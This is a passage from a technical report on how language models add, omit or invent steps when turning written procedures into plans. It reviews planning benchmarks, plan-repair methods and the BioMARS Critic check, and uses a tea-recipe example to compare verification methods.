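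When the models planned directly, Llama 3.1 405B did best on the problems that had a solution. It wrote a working plan for 85% of them and the shortest possible plan for 69%. For the other 16%, its plan worked but was longer than necessary, so nearly one in five working plans had at least one superfluous step. The prompt had asked for short plans. Because the problems used meaningless names, the extra steps can't have come from familiar procedures, so models evidently add steps for other reasons too.

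In the translation test, the models only had to describe each problem in JSON. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 did this perfectly, without omitting or inventing anything. A planner that receives a correct description can find the shortest plan, so translating first is clearly better for these two models.

Kang draws the same conclusion more generally, but it doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5 72B and two 8-billion-parameter models failed to write valid JSON more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote valid JSON, but on average it invented more than six elements and omitted more than six others. A planner would treat the invented elements as facts.

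The conditions were also unusually favourable, because each prompt contained six worked examples and template sentences stated every input and output. A recipe that calls for "melted butter" without a step for melting it would be a harder test.

In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the model writes an outline with little punctuation, and a compiler turns it into the JSON that the workflow software needs. With this method, 99–100% of the JSON was valid. The remaining errors were missing content and wrong values, which the compiler can't correct because it never reads the source.

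The shortest plan that meets a formal goal can leave out important steps of the procedure. If the goal for the tea recipe is only that the mug contains hot water and no tea bag, a planner can skip both adding the tea bag and waiting four minutes. The person who writes the goal has to include everything in the procedure that matters.

### Repairing plans with wrong actions

Software may be able to remove hallucinated actions from a plan. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, tried this on classic planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. An ordinary planner first solved each puzzle, and its solution served as a reference. The repair software paired the model's actions with the most similar ones in the reference and labelled unmatched actions redundant. It then tried swapping the names of the blocks, shifting the order of the actions, and keeping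 only the actions that the plan shared with the reference.

These repairs raised the overall success rate from 21.9% to 27.5%, because most of the plans were too far from correct for them to fix. On average, only the first 2.65 actions could run, while the reference plans had 8.4 actions. In a last stage, the planner finished each plan from the point where it went wrong. This always worked, but in 52% of the cases where the model had made some progress, the planner needed as many steps as it would have needed from the start.

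OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, had a different problem. It solved 79% of the block puzzles, and keeping only the shared actions raised this to 100%. Since this repair only deletes actions, virtually all of its failed plans must have contained the complete correct plan plus extra actions. These could be invented actions, or perhaps false starts that the model wrote down before correcting itself. Other strong models gained less, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rising from 63% to 70% and o4-mini from 94% to 95%.

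Armony and colleagues needed a correct plan before they could repair an incorrect one, so their method is more useful for analysis than for solving puzzles. This is less of a limitation when the plan is based on a written procedure, because the procedure can serve as the reference.

### Comparing a plan with its source

The laboratory system BioMARS 2.0 uses fixed rules for part of this comparison. In *BioMARS 2.0*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how language models find a scientific article, extract its operations and timings, arrange them into a plan and write it up as a protocol. Each step of the plan includes an identifier and the source sentences that support it. A program called Critic then compares the protocol with the plan and reports steps that are missing, repeated, unknown or out of order. It also checks numbers and citations.

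Such a check needs no judgement. If the plan has steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the protocol has 1, 3, 2, 2 and 7, then step 4 is missing, step 2 appears twice, step 7 is not in the plan, and steps 2 and 3 are swapped. Unlike the human annotators, and possibly unlike GPT-4 as a judge, the check always gives the same answer for the same protocol.

However, Critic compares the protocol with the plan, not with the article. If a model invents a step while making the plan, the protocol will reproduce it and Critic will find no difference. The connection to the article depends on an earlier check, in which a program confirms that the quotations supporting the extracted operations and timings occur in the text. This check catches a made-up quotation but not a real one that is unrelated to the step.

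Qiu and colleagues compared BioMARS with a standard system that retrieves articles and writes protocols from them. Across 47 tasks and four language models, BioMARS raised the average quality score by 14.5% to 20.9%. Because the experiment changed the whole process at once, Critic may have contributed little to the gain. The scoring also did not deduct task-scope points for related supplementary material, which could easily include sensible but unsupported steps.

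A second test is closer to the question of added steps. Two models turned 119 protocol steps into commands for a laboratory robot with 13 functions. The score for choosing the right operations was

30 × 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of required operations in the plan, FN the number missing, and FP the number of unjustified extra ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen 3.6 Flash averaged 94.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 93.2. This is an F1 score under another name, so additions and omissions again share one figure, but neither can have been very common.

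The models did worse on details. For values that the text stated, Qwen scored 83.3 and DeepSeek 71.6. In one case DeepSeek correctly had the robot remove the old growth medium, add new medium and return the dish to the incubator, but named the wrong medium.

Both models handled missing information well, scoring 97.9 and 95.7. For example, when the text gave no volume for a transfer, they set the volume to null in the command. This is encouraging evidence for letting a model mark information as missing, and it comes from real procedures, though only 47 steps tested it.

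### An invented step that runs without error

Suppose a kitchen robot has the three-line tea recipe and a model gives it this plan. Warming the mug means rinsing it with hot water and emptying it.

| Plan step | Source line |
|---|---|
| Boil the water | none |
| Warm the mug | none |
| Pour the boiling water over the tea bag in the mug | 1 |
| Leave it for four minutes | 2 |
| Take out the bag | 3 |

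A robot that follows a tea-making plan with an unsupported step, warming the mug, still makes a good cup of tea. Nothing in the run shows that the step is unsupported, and the mug ends up at about the same temperature as it would have without it.

The next table shows how different checks would treat the two added steps. An ideal check would flag warming the mug but accept boiling the water, which the recipe implies.

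| Check | Warm the mug | Boil the water |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can perform the action | accepted | accepted |
| The required objects are available | accepted | accepted |
| The final state is correct | accepted | accepted |
| Each step has its own source line | flagged | flagged |
| The plan fails without the step | flagged | accepted |

Comparing the source lines catches the invented step, but it also flags the implied one. The model can't easily avoid this by citing line 1 as the source for the first three steps, because the program would then report line 1 as repeated. Splitting a long instruction into two steps would cause the same false alarm.

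Rerunning the plan with one flagged step removed at a time distinguishes the two, because only the run that skips boiling the water fails. This is the deletion test from the beginning of the report, with a simulator in place of human judgement. It should apply only to steps with no source line of their own, because the robot could also skip the four-minute wait, which does have a source line, without any error.

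For this test, someone other than the model, such as the robot's maker, should specify what each action requires. If the model writes the requirements itself and states that pouring needs a warm mug, the plan will fail without the warming step, and the invented step will look necessary.

The model can also label a step with the wrong source line. Suppose it leaves out the four-minute wait and puts "Add milk" in its place, labelled as line 2. Every line number still appears once and in the right order, so the comparison finds no error, and the robot serves weak tea with milk. To catch the mistake, a person or an entailment model has to check "Add milk" against "Leave it for four minutes".
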